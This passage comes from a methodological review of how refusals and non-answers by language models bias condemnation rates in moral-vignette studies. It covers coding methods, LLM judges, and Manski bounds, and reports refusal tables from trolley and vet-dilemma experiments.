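Other replies in that survey are hard to classify even with the three questions. Google's PaLM 2 returned an empty string for about 1% of the easy scenarios, which had an obvious right answer. Scherrer and colleagues treated this as a refusal, but a filter could have caused it. Schmidgall and colleagues later blamed filters when PaLM 2 left medical questions unanswered. Some of the smaller models began with "I cannot" because they were repeating part of their instructions, and then wrote random text. Scherrer and colleagues didn't count these replies as refusals in the easy scenarios. They reported fairly high refusal rates for three small models in the hard scenarios and noted that small models usually refused with a bare "I cannot", so some of those refusals may also have been copied from the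 instructions.

Sometimes a model both declines and condemns in the same reply, as in the chicken example in Kim and Kim's training data. For the sibling story, the coder should again check what the moral word describes. "I can't help with sexual content about relatives, which is harmful" condemns a kind of writing. "I won't discuss this story, because incest is always wrong" applies to what Julie and Mark did, so the coder records both a refusal and a verdict. The condemnation may still be a stock phrase from training, so researchers can report how many of their verdicts came from refusals and let readers judge.

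An undecided reply is a separate case. A careless coder might read the "I can't" in "I can see both sides, and I can't say whether it was wrong" as a refusal, but the model has addressed the question without reaching a verdict. Some of McHugh's participants also gave this kind of answer, by choosing the middle of the scale. Undecided replies therefore need their own label, which Scherrer and colleagues' scoring lacked. If a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in a given format, they entered 0.5, so a model that never answered got the same score as one that split evenly between the two actions.

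### What does a refusal express?

Researchers disagree about whether a refusal expresses a moral judgment. Some treat it as a habit the model picked up in safety training, from examples that paired certain topics with certain phrases. Kim and Kim's experiments support this view, and so does a philosophical argument about apologies, which many refusals begin with. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that chatbots produce apology-like text because they echo what people say, and that there are reasons to doubt that a chatbot is the kind of agent that can apologize. If they are right, the words "I'm sorry, I'm not comfortable discussing this" are poor evidence of either regret or discomfort.

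Refusal rates also vary with factors that have no moral content, such as model size and the answer format a prompt requires. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put 414 questions from American opinion surveys to six open chat models. The smallest Llama 2 model refused about half of them, and the largest refused fewer than a tenth. Five of the six models refused most often when the prompt was least strict about the answer's format, even though the questions were the same.

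Zappavigna (2025) finds moral positioning in the refusals themselves. *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, published in New Media & Society, analyzes how chatbots turn down "unsafe" requests, using systemic functional linguistics, which studies how wording sets up a relationship between speakers and conveys approval or disapproval. The refusals open with an apology but then tend to escalate, with judgments of what is proper throughout, so on this account the chatbot is also regulating the user's morals.

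This finding is about wording, and it can be true even if all of the wording comes from training. It also concerns requests that the chatbot treated as unsafe, where the moral language is naturally about the user's request. If someone asks whether the siblings Julie and Mark did wrong, the chatbot might give the same sort of rebuke for asking. A coder would then find moral language in the response but no verdict on the siblings.

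Two refusals can decline the same request with different amounts of moral language. *As an AI language model I cannot*, a study of how users see such denials, compared a brief denial without reasons to factual, diverting and opinionated ones, and users perceived the styles differently. A developer who switched from the brief style to the opinionated one would make a model sound more judgmental without changing what it declines to discuss. Some refusals have no moral content. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, separates refusals on ethical grounds from those that cite technical limits. A reply that the model has no access to some information belongs with the second kind.

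*Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (Flynn, 2026) goes further and treats refusal as a "diagnostic signal" of how a company has trained its system. Flynn gave 13 AI systems passages from Flynn's own science fiction novels, about a robot child whose family is too poor to repair her hand and a robot army built without the capacity for hope, and asked moral questions with no agreed answer. The study sorts failures to engage into five categories: outright refusal, a retreat into general talk about ethics, policy language in place of reasoning, an answer to an easier question, and an open admission that the question can't be resolved. Flynn values open admission most, as a sign of honesty about the limits of the system's moral knowledge. It would count as undecided in the three-question scheme.

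The categories are useful, but the evidence that they diagnose anything is weak. Flynn doesn't report how many replies fell into each one. The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of who did the main scoring. In one it was Claude, and in the other it was the lead analyst, without Claude. This matters because Claude received the only perfect score. Each system's score comes from a single session. Microsoft's Copilot answered the main set of questions in cautious, policy-safe language, but when asked in a follow-up whether a robot with a soul could be damned, it replied bluntly that a being that cannot be damned is "a pet or a tool". Flynn suggests that Copilot's guardrails may depend on the style of the question. If so, a cautious reply to one story doesn't reliably predict how the system will respond to another.

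The narrower claim that matters for a study of taboo stories is that a refusal expresses condemnation of the act. If it did, refusals should depend on the moral content of the question and stay the same when irrelevant features change. The evidence contradicts both predictions. In Galarnyk's study, the sexual rules that one model refused took opposite moral positions. Wang and colleagues saw refusals fall when only the format changed, and Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that a Claude model's refusals of two dilemmas about a vet depended on a reasoning setting. None of these studies used the sibling story, but together they show that a refusal is poor evidence that a model judges an act to be wrong.

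It is still partly right to read a refusal as a moral judgment, because somebody at a company decides which topics a model should avoid, and that decision involves values. Dai and colleagues describe refusals as both reflecting company policy and subtly shaping public discourse. A refusal to discuss Julie and Mark may therefore be evidence of what a developer considers risky, as long as the developer intended the refusal and it isn't a side effect of training on other requests.

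### Coding thousands of replies by machine

Reading 10,000 replies by hand takes a long time, so most large studies automate the coding. The simplest method is keyword matching. A script finds "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" and records a refusal, or finds "wrong" and records a condemnation. These rules would misclassify "I cannot see anything wrong with what they did" as both a refusal and a condemnation.

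Wang and colleagues measured how badly this can go. They labeled 2,070 written replies from five of their models by hand, recording which answer option each reply had chosen or whether the model had refused, and then tested several automatic coders against those labels:

| Automatic coder | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Matching text strings | 55% |
| A small language model without examples | 35% |
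| The same model with four examples in the prompt | 72% |
| The same model fine-tuned on 80 labeled replies | 96% |
| The same model fine-tuned on about 1,000 labeled replies | 99% |

Most of the improvement came from 80 hand-labeled replies, which take an afternoon to label. But the test replies came from the same models and survey as the training replies. A coder trained on answers about public policy could do much worse on replies about incest, where disclaimers are likely to be more common and verdicts less explicit.

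Another shortcut is to use the model's first-token probabilities instead of its reply. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible first token, which is a word or part of a word. If the question offers options A, B and C, the researcher compares the probabilities of those three letters and records the most likely one as the model's answer. This method always produces an answer, even if the model would have started its reply with "Sure" or gone on to refuse.

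The letter chosen by the first-token method often disagreed with the model's written answer. On the opinion questions, the mismatch was 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, but a considerable part had nothing to do with safety. One version of Wang and colleagues' prompt included a format example that happened to end in "Answer: C". With that prompt, the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% under a prompt without such an example. The same model's written answers were spread more evenly.

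Wang and colleagues' most relevant result for moral research comes from the moral scenarios section of a general knowledge test. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in that section when it answered in writing, yet the first-token method still produced an answer to each. Researchers who used this method on the Julie and Mark story could report a verdict from a model that had refused every time. The letter may reveal a leaning that the refusal hides, but the "C" result shows that it can also reflect the layout of the prompt. These models are old, and the larger ones did better, so the percentages don't describe current systems, but the method still can't record a refusal that begins after the first token.

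Many studies now use a second language model as a judge to label each reply. This handles sentences like "I cannot see anything wrong" far better than a keyword search does, but the judge needs clear categories. Lipphardt's classifiers disagreed widely about what counted as soft moderation. In Flynn's study, Gemini Pro as judge gave Claude, Grok and Copilot 9 out of 12 each on the question about damnation, while Copilot Pro gave them 12, 11 and 9. The difference came from one part of the scoring guide, which didn't specify whether the question had to be directly about the system itself.

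Software can also count a reply as a refusal when the model declines only the requested format. In a part of Huang's study that used numeric ratings, the software flagged 121 replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals. In 118 of them, the model discussed the dilemma and declined only to give a rating. Of those replies, 81 were about assisted suicide. A researcher who trusted the flag would have concluded that the model wouldn't discuss assisted suicide.

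### A judge that only transcribes

Huang's study has the most carefully checked procedure so far for getting verdicts out of free text. It started from a problem with short answers, which is that models can favor the word "yes" or "no", or whichever option comes first, regardless of the question. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored "no" so strongly that its answers to "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" often contradicted each other. This bias measured 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, so a one-word "no" from such a model may be mostly a result of the bias rather than a verdict.

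So Huang removed the answer words. The procedure works like this:

1. The model reads one of 20 established moral dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action. One course follows a cost-benefit calculation, and the other follows a moral rule.
2. It then describes in its own words what should be done, without a scale, a yes or no, or a letter. Huang used 12 wordings of this request.
3. A separate judge model reads the reply and records which course it commits to. If the reply commits to neither, the judge records "no clear commitment". Refusals go into a class of their own.
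4. A second judge from a different company codes the same replies.

The judge only records the decision stated in the reply, not whether that decision is good or how deep the reasoning goes. Because "no clear commitment" is a permitted label, the judge never has to assign a vague answer to one of the two courses.

Huang collected 23,035 replies this way from 21 model configurations. The two judges, a Claude Opus model and a GPT model, agreed on 99.3% of the 22,741 replies that both coded. Both found a commitment in 22,471 replies, and they always agreed on its direction. All 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had committed to anything. The GPT judge was stricter, and the published counts imply that in 146 of the 159 cases it found no commitment where the Opus judge found one.

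Huang tested the judges by reversing the order of the two courses of action in their prompt and by replacing the labels for those courses with neutral ones. Neither change turned a committed verdict into its opposite, and the few verdicts that changed all moved into or out of "no clear commitment". Across the dilemmas, a model's transcribed decisions also correlated at about 0.87 with its ratings on a numeric scale, and equally well with its yes-or-no answers once Huang had balanced out the influence of the words. The judges are therefore unlikely to have invented the verdicts.

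Agreement was lower on borderline cases. Huang chose a sample of 120 replies heavy in disagreements and vague answers, and coded them without seeing the judges' labels. Huang matched the Opus judge on 87.9% of them and the GPT judge on 78.3%, while the two judges matched each other on only 73.3%. When Huang recoded 25 replies without knowing which ones were repeats, the new labels matched the old in 88% of cases, so even one careful coder is not fully consistent about what counts as a commitment. When Huang and a judge both saw a commitment, they almost always agreed on what it was.

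The Opus judge also refused to code 294 replies, all of them about the two veterinary dilemmas. The GPT judge coded the same replies and found a clear commitment in 291, so the missing data came from the Opus judge rather than the models under study. Replies about sex between siblings could trigger the same behavior, so a study that uses a model judge should count the judge's refusals separately from those of the models it tests.

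Adapting the procedure to Julie and Mark would be easy. "Wrong" and "not wrong" would replace the two courses of action, and the other labels could stay. The judges would probably agree less often, though. In Huang's dilemmas, models had to choose between two actions spelled out in the prompt, and they nearly always did. Models asked whether something is wrong are more likely to give the legal asides, remarks about sensitivity and half-verdicts that the judges found hardest to agree on. For a set of replies with many disclaimers, the 73.3% agreement from Huang's hard sample may be a more realistic expectation than 99.3%.

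## How non-answers bias a condemnation rate

Once every reply has a label, the researcher has to turn the labels into a percentage. Suppose the researcher sends a vignette to a model N times and calls each attempt a run. A of the replies contain a usable verdict, and C of those verdicts are that the act is wrong. The remaining N − A replies are non-answers. The same labels then give three different condemnation rates, depending on what the researcher does with the non-answers. Here are the formulas with invented numbers for two stories:

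| | Formula | Sibling story | Non-sexual taboo story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | N | 200 | 200 |
| Replies with a verdict | A | 80 | 190 |
| Verdicts of "wrong" | C | 32 | 76 |
| Answered-only rate | C/A | 40% | 40% |
| Rate if non-answers count as condemnation | (C + N − A)/N | 76% | 43% |
| Rate if non-answers count as no condemnation | C/N | 16% | 38% |

A researcher who drops the non-answers finds that the model condemns both acts equally often. If the researcher uses the same replies but counts refusals as condemnation, the condemnation rate for the sibling story is 33 points higher than for the other story, and the model appears to have a special aversion to incest.

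### The lowest and highest possible rates

Without further assumptions about the non-answers, the last two rows of the table give the lowest and highest condemnation rates that fit the data. If none of the non-answers would have been condemnations, the true rate is C/N, the observed share of runs that ended in condemnation. If all of them would have been, the true rate is higher by (N − A)/N. The gap between the two rates therefore equals the share of non-answers, which is 60 percentage points for the sibling story and 5 for the other one.

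Based on the same numbers, the true condemnation rate for the siblings could be anywhere from 27 points lower than for the other story (16% against 43%) to 38 points higher (76% against 38%). The data therefore can't show which act the model condemns more.

Economists call these limits Manski's bounds, after Charles Manski, who published them in 1989. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies them to election polls. In one of its examples, the New York Times and Siena College interviewed 1,532 voters after calling more than 113,000, a response rate of about 1.4%. The pollsters reported a margin of error of 2.8 points, which covers only random sampling error and not any error from missing the people who never responded.

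More runs would not narrow the bounds, because the new runs would include non-answers too. With 20,000 runs of the sibling story and the same proportions, the usual margin of error on the answered-only rate would shrink from about 11 points to about 1, but the bounds would still be 16% and 76%.

If a researcher must give a single number and knows nothing about the non-answers, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the bounds, here 46%. It can be wrong by at most 30 points, while the answered-only rate of 40% can be wrong by up to 36. Scherrer and colleagues' score of 0.5 for a missing answer follows the same logic.

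Some statisticians consider such bounds too wide to be worth reporting. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) reports that William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but that Cochran later played it down for this reason. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that worst-case bounds on a difference between two conditions often include zero, as they do here. Manski argues that researchers should start from the wide interval and narrow it with assumptions they can defend. However, stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

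### What is the missing verdict?

A voter who hangs up on a pollster may still prefer one of the candidates, but when a model declines to judge Julie and Mark, it's less obvious what is missing.

A blocked reply is the easier case because the missing verdict is well defined. It is the verdict the model wrote, or would have written with the filter off, though the researcher may have no way to see it.

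A refusal is the model's complete reply, with no hidden verdict behind it. Researchers who refer to "the verdict it would have given" therefore need to specify what would have been different. The phrase could mean the verdict on another run of the same prompt, since a model may refuse once and answer the next time. It could also mean the verdict under a wording the model accepts, or the verdict of a copy trained without refusal statements, as in Kim and Kim. These verdicts could produce different condemnation rates.

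Medical researchers have a similar problem, because nobody can observe how a patient would have done on a treatment they did not receive. Manski shows that bounds of the same form apply there, with a width equal to the share of patients who received something else. The 16% and 76% limits likewise hold for any of these definitions, provided the researcher does not change the 80 observed verdicts. But the true rate may differ between definitions, so researchers who estimate it should state which definition they use.

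### Missing not at random

The answered-only rate is correct if the non-answers would have contained the same share of condemnations as the answers. That would happen if the model's refusals had no connection to the verdict it would have given. Statisticians call such data missing at random. They call data missing not at random when the chance of a missing answer depends on what the answer would have been.

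*How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) reports that 31% of US federal employees who responded to a survey were not satisfied. The estimate rises to 34% if non-respondents resemble respondents with the same characteristics. Both figures may be wrong if dissatisfaction itself makes people less likely to respond.

For the sibling story, the size and direction of the error depend on how many of the 120 non-answers would have been condemnations:

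| Non-answers that would have been condemnations | True rate | Answered-only rate (40%) | Counted as condemnation (76%) | Counted as no condemnation (16%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 30 points too low | 6 points too high | 54 points too low |
| 40% | 40% | correct | 36 points too high | 24 points too low |
| 10% | 22% | 18 points too high | 54 points too high | 6 points too low |

Counting every non-answer as condemnation gives the highest rate the model could have had if it had answered every time, and counting them all as no condemnation gives the lowest. The rate calculated from answers alone can be too high or too low. Its error is the share of non-answers multiplied by the difference between the condemnation rate in the answers and the rate the non-answers would have had.

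The answered-only rate could plausibly be too low or too high. Safety training often pairs refusals with moral criticism, so a model might decline mostly on the runs where it would otherwise have condemned the siblings, which would make the rate too low. But developers may also have trained the model not to appear to approve of incest. It might then decline mostly where it would have written "not wrong", and the rate would be too high. The 80 answered replies don't show which happened.

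If a filter on the prompt blocks only some runs of the same prompt, the blocks are probably unrelated to the model's verdict. A filter on the reply, however, may block a reply because of the verdict it contains.

### Two versions of the same story

Many experiments change one detail of a vignette and compare the condemnation rates. For example, one version might state that both adult siblings agreed, and the other might leave this out. If the second version draws more refusals, the comparison can go wrong in two ways. In this invented example, each version gets 200 runs:

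| Case | Version | Rate with no refusals | Refusals | Refused runs that would have been condemnations | Answered-only rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False change | Consent stated | 60% | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| False change | Consent left out | 60% | 100 | 90 | 30% |
| Hidden change | Consent stated | 40% | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Hidden change | Consent left out | 70% | 100 | 100 | 40% |

In the first case, leaving out any mention of consent does not change the model's verdicts, but it makes the model appear far more tolerant. In the second, the same omission raises condemnation by 30 points, yet the rates calculated from answers alone are identical. The numbers are extreme to make the effect easy to see. A smaller difference in refusals would produce a smaller error, which might be harder to notice because the result would look plausible.

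Non-answers vary between conditions in real experiments. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave models materials from four political opinion studies. In the study about an energy law, Claude 3 Haiku gave non-answers only when the prompt encouraged party loyalty, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku often gave them when it did not. In a study about oil drilling and immigration, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered in 6 of 47 runs in one control condition and none of 47 in the other. Six other models also had high rates of non-answers in that study's control conditions. Missing answers are a particular problem there because the researchers compared the opinions in every other condition with the control.

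Pate and colleagues dropped a model from an analysis if more than 10% of its replies were missing in any condition. This avoids comparisons like those in the table above, but it limits the results to models that rarely failed to answer.

Including refusals in the data can also mislead if they are scored as harmless. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, tested this with demographic bias rather than moral verdicts. They asked three small open models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room. Only Llama 3.1 refused, and it did so for 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. With refusals dropped, replies about North Koreans scored 2.16 times as high as those about Americans on a count of biased words. Including refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, because a polite refusal contains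 few biased words. Llama's more frequent refusals of prompts about North Koreans therefore made their treatment seem fairer.

In a second set of prompts, the original search pattern missed 20 of Llama's refusals about North Koreans because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't" and the pattern matched only straight ones. Without a correction, the refusal rate for North Koreans would have appeared to be 1.15 times the rate for Americans instead of 1.76 times. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the score for its completed replies. A vignette study can do the same for each version of a story.

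### Average ratings

The same problem affects ratings, such as the five-step wrongness scale (0 to 4). Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, gives the bounds for an average. The average is lowest if every missing rating would have been at the bottom of the scale, and highest if every one would have been at the top.

Suppose the model rates the sibling story on 80 of 200 runs, with an average of 2.5. The rated runs contribute 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.0. The missing 60% can add between 0 and 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so the true average lies between 1.0 and 3.4. This range covers almost everything from mild disapproval to severe condemnation. If the non-sexual story has the same average but only 10 missing ratings, its true average lies between about 2.4 and 2.6.

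If a researcher replaces missing ratings with a fixed score, the average depends on the score chosen. If every missing rating becomes a 4, the sibling story averages 3.4. If every one becomes a 2, the middle of the scale, it averages 2.2. Galarnyk and colleagues' fixed score for refusals had a similar effect.

### Answers that disappear before the count

Non-answers can also cause researchers to throw away good answers when a study requires a complete questionnaire from each run, or answers to the same questions from each model.

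*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) provides an older example of the first. The researchers gave language models a questionnaire about abstract moral principles and 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes in the same session. Each model went through 100 sessions with the questionnaire first and 100 with the vignettes first. The researchers kept a session only if it contained exactly 100 answers, all within the permitted scales, so one missing or out-of-range answer led them to discard the whole session.

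Nunes and colleagues discarded 41 Claude 2.1 sessions when the vignettes came first and only 1 when they came second. They discarded all but 3 of Gemini Pro's 200 sessions, mostly because the number of answers was wrong, and then dropped the model. They had already dropped Llama 2 because its answers exceeded its length limit. For GPT-4, the paper's text reports 18 discarded sessions, but its table of valid sessions implies 11.

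Nunes and colleagues do not report any of these exclusions as refusals, and many may have been formatting errors. But a model that skipped one sexual vignette would also have produced the wrong number of answers, and the published counts don't separate skipped vignettes from formatting errors. The exclusions also left Claude with 158 sessions, 99 with the questionnaire first and 59 with the vignettes first, so the combined results give more weight to the questionnaire-first order.

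A rule like this can turn a low rate of non-answers into a large loss of data. If a model had a 1% chance of failing on each of 68 vignettes, independently, about half of its sessions would contain at least one failure. The researchers would discard those sessions, including the many valid answers in them.

The alternative is to use every valid answer, regardless of what happened in the rest of the session. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) does this for ten questions from an American election survey. Of 5,441 human respondents, 83.8% answered all ten. Requiring complete answers would have removed the other 16.2%, who were not a random group. In this case the non-answers had little effect on the study's main comparison. Ranking the groups and questions by how well the model matched them gave a similar order with and without the non-answers (a rank correlation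 of 0.90).

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, August 2026) put 53 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, 20 times each, and compared the replies with those of about 50,000 people. To compare all models on the same questions, the researchers removed 8 that at least one model had never answered. Most of these were about controversial topics or specific institutions, and one was about how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment.

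The five DeepSeek and Mistral models had each answered all 53 questions at least once, but the study removed the same 8 questions from their results as from every other model's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered 7 of the questions, so it alone could have caused most of the exclusions. Removing the questions also lowered some models' rates of refused and invalid answers, which the study doesn't separate. Claude Opus 4.7's rate fell from 20.8% to 11.8%.

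The effect on the main results was modest. GPT-5.5's score for agreement with the human respondents fell from 0.607 to 0.581, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0.695 to 0.699, and the top six models stayed in the same order. Wightman and colleagues also resampled the replies, including refusals, and found that the differences between social groups were stable even though the models' overall scores changed. The exclusions seem defensible for their purpose, but they would distort a study of taboo stories more, because the questions most likely to be excluded are the ones the study is about. If one model refused every incest vignette, the average for all models would cover only the milder stories.

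### What a statistical correction would need

Survey researchers have several ways to correct for missing answers. Each relies on assumptions that are often harder to defend for a language model than for a person.

Weighting is the most common correction for nonresponse. If young people respond less often, a pollster gives more weight to the young people who did respond. As Dominitz and Manski explain, this works only if respondents and non-respondents within each group have the same opinions, and it can make the bias worse if they don't. If several wordings of the Julie and Mark question have different refusal rates, a researcher could use weights to balance them. But repeated runs of one wording have no age or other characteristic to weight by. The researcher would have to assume that the refused runs match the answered ones, which is the same assumption behind the answered-only rate.

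Imputation fills the gaps with artificial answers. If a researcher draws 120 verdicts at random from the 80 real ones, the condemnation rate stays at about 40%, but the data now appear to contain 200 verdicts. The statistician Donald Rubin recommended repeating the process several times to show how much the result varies with the values drawn. Manski argues that repetition doesn't solve the main problem, because the estimate is right only if the average of the artificial answers equals the average of the missing ones, and researchers can't check that from the data. He quotes a US Census Bureau document in which the Bureau admits that it "does not know how close the imputed values are to the actual values."

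Selection models try to estimate how the missing answers differ from the recorded ones. Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, extrapolate from reluctant respondents to people who didn't respond at all. They measure reluctance by how respondents to a 2024 American election survey rated the interview. People who disliked it were also less satisfied with their lives. With an assumed nonresponse rate of 65%, the correction raised the estimated share of people in the two least satisfied categories from 11% to 31%, but it hardly changed the estimates of opinion on the death penalty.

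The method of Lafférs and colleagues requires a good measure of reluctance among those who answered, and an assumption about the statistical link between reluctance and opinion. A factor that affects whether someone answers, but not what they answer, would also help. For a model, the obvious measure of reluctance is a disclaimer before the verdict, but data from Kashif and colleagues suggest that this may not work. Llama refused prompts about North Koreans about twice as often as those about Americans, but when it answered, it opened with a disclaimer about being an AI at similar rates, in 7 of 17 replies about North Koreans and 18 of 40 about Americans.

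Weaker assumptions can still narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), a study of HIV rates in Malawi, separates test results missing for unrelated reasons, such as careless record keeping, from other missing results. If 40 of the 120 non-answers to the sibling story were server failures unrelated to the reply, the researcher can leave those runs out. That leaves 32 condemnations and 80 unexplained non-answers in 160 runs, and the bounds narrow from 16–76% to 20–70%.

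Another option is to combine several wordings of the same question. Suppose three wordings give bounds of 16–76%, 30–60% and 45–90%. If the true condemnation rate is the same for all three, it must lie where the intervals overlap, between 45% and 60%. Manski uses this method for patients of different doctors. With a language model, the weak point is the assumption that wording affects refusals but not verdicts. If the intervals don't overlap and sampling error can't explain the gap, the wording must have changed the verdicts too.

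## Cases in which refusals changed a moral finding

The studies in this section concern a runaway trolley, a vet's dilemma, abortion and unjust rules rather than sexual taboos. They show how non-answers can distort a moral finding, but not how large the distortion would be for the Julie and Mark story. Their numbers come from real replies, unlike the invented counts used so far to illustrate bias. In two of the studies, a model that refused under one condition answered under another, which gives some idea of what it might have said had it not refused.

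### A moral difference made largely of non-answers

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill several people, and pulling a lever would send it down a track where it would kill only one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the group is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. The utilitarian choice in both is to sacrifice one person to save more lives.

In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl gave the two dilemmas to two OpenAI models. They reported that o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, was "decisively more utilitarian" than GPT-4o, which does not. They took this as clear evidence that reasoning makes language models' answers more utilitarian.

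Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which answer without reasoning first, and with the reasoning models o3 and o3-mini, since OpenAI had retired o1-mini. The original prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" without describing the scenario, and allowed only a yes or no, plus the number of people who would die. Himmelreich sent it 1,000 times to each model, did the same for the footbridge, and found the same broad pattern, with GPT-4o answering yes less often than the reasoning models.

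The next step was to vary the prompt, with 100 runs for each combination of model, dilemma and wording. One version swapped "Yes or No" for "No or Yes". Another replaced the opening sentence with a full description of the scenario. The last asked whether it was morally permissible to pull the lever, instead of "Should I". For the trolley problem, these were the shares of replies that said yes:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3 | o3-mini |
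|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| "No or Yes" | 14% | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Scenario described | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| "Morally permissible" | 99% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever in 14% of the runs and no in 17%. The other 69% were non-answers, made up of 21% refusals and 48% replies that discussed the dilemma without a clear answer. Many of these opened with an apology for not being able to give a straightforward answer and then went on at length. Reported alone, the 14% could wrongly suggest that GPT-4o objects to pulling the lever. Dropping the non-answers wouldn't have helped much, because only 14 of the 31 clear answers were yes, or 45%, which is still less than half the rate under the last two wordings.

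Himmelreich concludes that refusals and indecision hid a utilitarian leaning. This explains most but not all of the gap. Even if every non-answer to the original prompt had been a yes, the total would have reached only 83%, because 17 replies said no. The new wordings produced 99% and 100%, so they must also have changed some verdicts. Such a change is easy to understand in the permissibility version, because someone can consistently think that pulling the lever is allowed and still not advise a friend to do it.

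The request for advice seems to have led to non-answers only when the prompt also mentioned a famous problem without describing it. Himmelreich attributes the non-answers to "Should I", which asks the model for advice and may therefore set off its safety training. But the version with the full scenario changed only the opening sentence and still asked for advice, and GPT-4o said yes every time, so the request can't have been enough on its own.

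Even a complete set of answers can reflect very little moral judgment. GPT-4o-mini had no missing answers on the original prompt, and its result was 100%, but it also answered "Yes" to the trolley problem when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

### The same refusals, hiding opposite answers

The footbridge results show that GPT-4o sometimes rejects the utilitarian choice even when it answers. It said no to pushing the person in 97% to 100% of runs under all four wordings, and never said yes. It almost always gave an answer, and the changes that had produced near-unanimous approval of pulling the lever in the trolley case made no difference.

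On this dilemma it was the reasoning models that refused. These are the results for o3-mini:

| Prompt | Yes | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 86% |
| "No or Yes" | 2% | 52% |
| Scenario described | 71% | 0% |
| "Morally permissible" | 53% | 0% |

When Himmelreich reversed the order of the answer options, refusals fell by 34 percentage points and "no" answers rose by the same amount, from 12% to 46%, while "yes" answers stayed at 2%. The o3 model's refusals likewise fell from 55% to 28%, and its "no" answers rose from 40% to 66%. Someone who had run only these two versions would reasonably infer that the refusals had been hiding disapproval of the push.

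Comparing the original prompt with the full description would suggest the opposite. With the scenario spelled out, o3-mini stopped refusing and approved of the push in 71% of runs. The verdict it would have given instead of refusing therefore depends on which wording replaces the original prompt.

The original claim about reasoning still partly holds. When the footbridge prompt described the scenario, the answer was yes in 43% of runs with o3, 71% with o3-mini, and none with the two models without reasoning. Refusals had hidden most of that difference in the original version. The one odd exception is again GPT-4o-mini, whose answer was yes in 92% of runs when the prompt asked whether pushing was morally permissible.

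### A drop from 30% to 14% in nine days

The 14% for GPT-4o on the original trolley prompt comes from March 14, 2026. Nine days earlier, in the larger run of 1,000 requests, the figure was 30.3%. Both runs used the same prompt and settings and, according to OpenAI's API, the same dated version of the model. A fall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 100 replies in the second run. Outright refusals rose from 13.7% to 21% over the same period.

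Response rates were stable within each session, which suggests that something changed between the two sessions. Himmelreich considers a change to OpenAI's safety filters plausible, since these operate outside the model, but could not rule out other changes in how the company runs the model. Himmelreich did not save the code that the API returns to identify the system behind each reply, so the cause remains unknown.

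The same thing could easily spoil an experiment with taboo vignettes. Suppose a researcher tests the sibling story one week and a non-sexual story the next. If the company adjusts a filter in between, the effect of that adjustment may look like a difference between the model's views of the two acts. The researcher won't be able to detect the adjustment from the model's version number.

### Two dilemmas that some Claude models would not judge

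The trolley experiment compared different wordings, whereas Huang's study of 20 moral dilemmas allows comparisons between models or settings with the same wording. Several Claude models consistently refused the two dilemmas that involve a vet. The table shows the share of prompts about these two dilemmas that received a usable answer in each of three formats. Huang calculated each model's main scores from the ratings.

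| Model and reasoning setting | Ratings | Yes or no | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, both settings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, both settings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, fixed reasoning budget | 100% | 71% | 56% |
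| Claude Opus 5, reasoning off | 38% | 29% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 46% | 35% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, both settings | 100% | 93–98% | 97% |
| Two Gemini models | 97–99% | 78–92% | 81–89% |
| Three GPT models, nine settings in all | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sonnet 4.6's refusals probably don't express a moral view of the dilemmas, because the model would have to hold that view under three reasoning settings and drop it under the fourth. With a fixed reasoning budget of up to 8,000 tokens, it refused none of its 480 rating prompts about the vet. With reasoning off or at low effort, it refused between 471 and 479 of the same 480. Huang ran these three settings within the same few days in late July 2026, so the date doesn't explain the difference.

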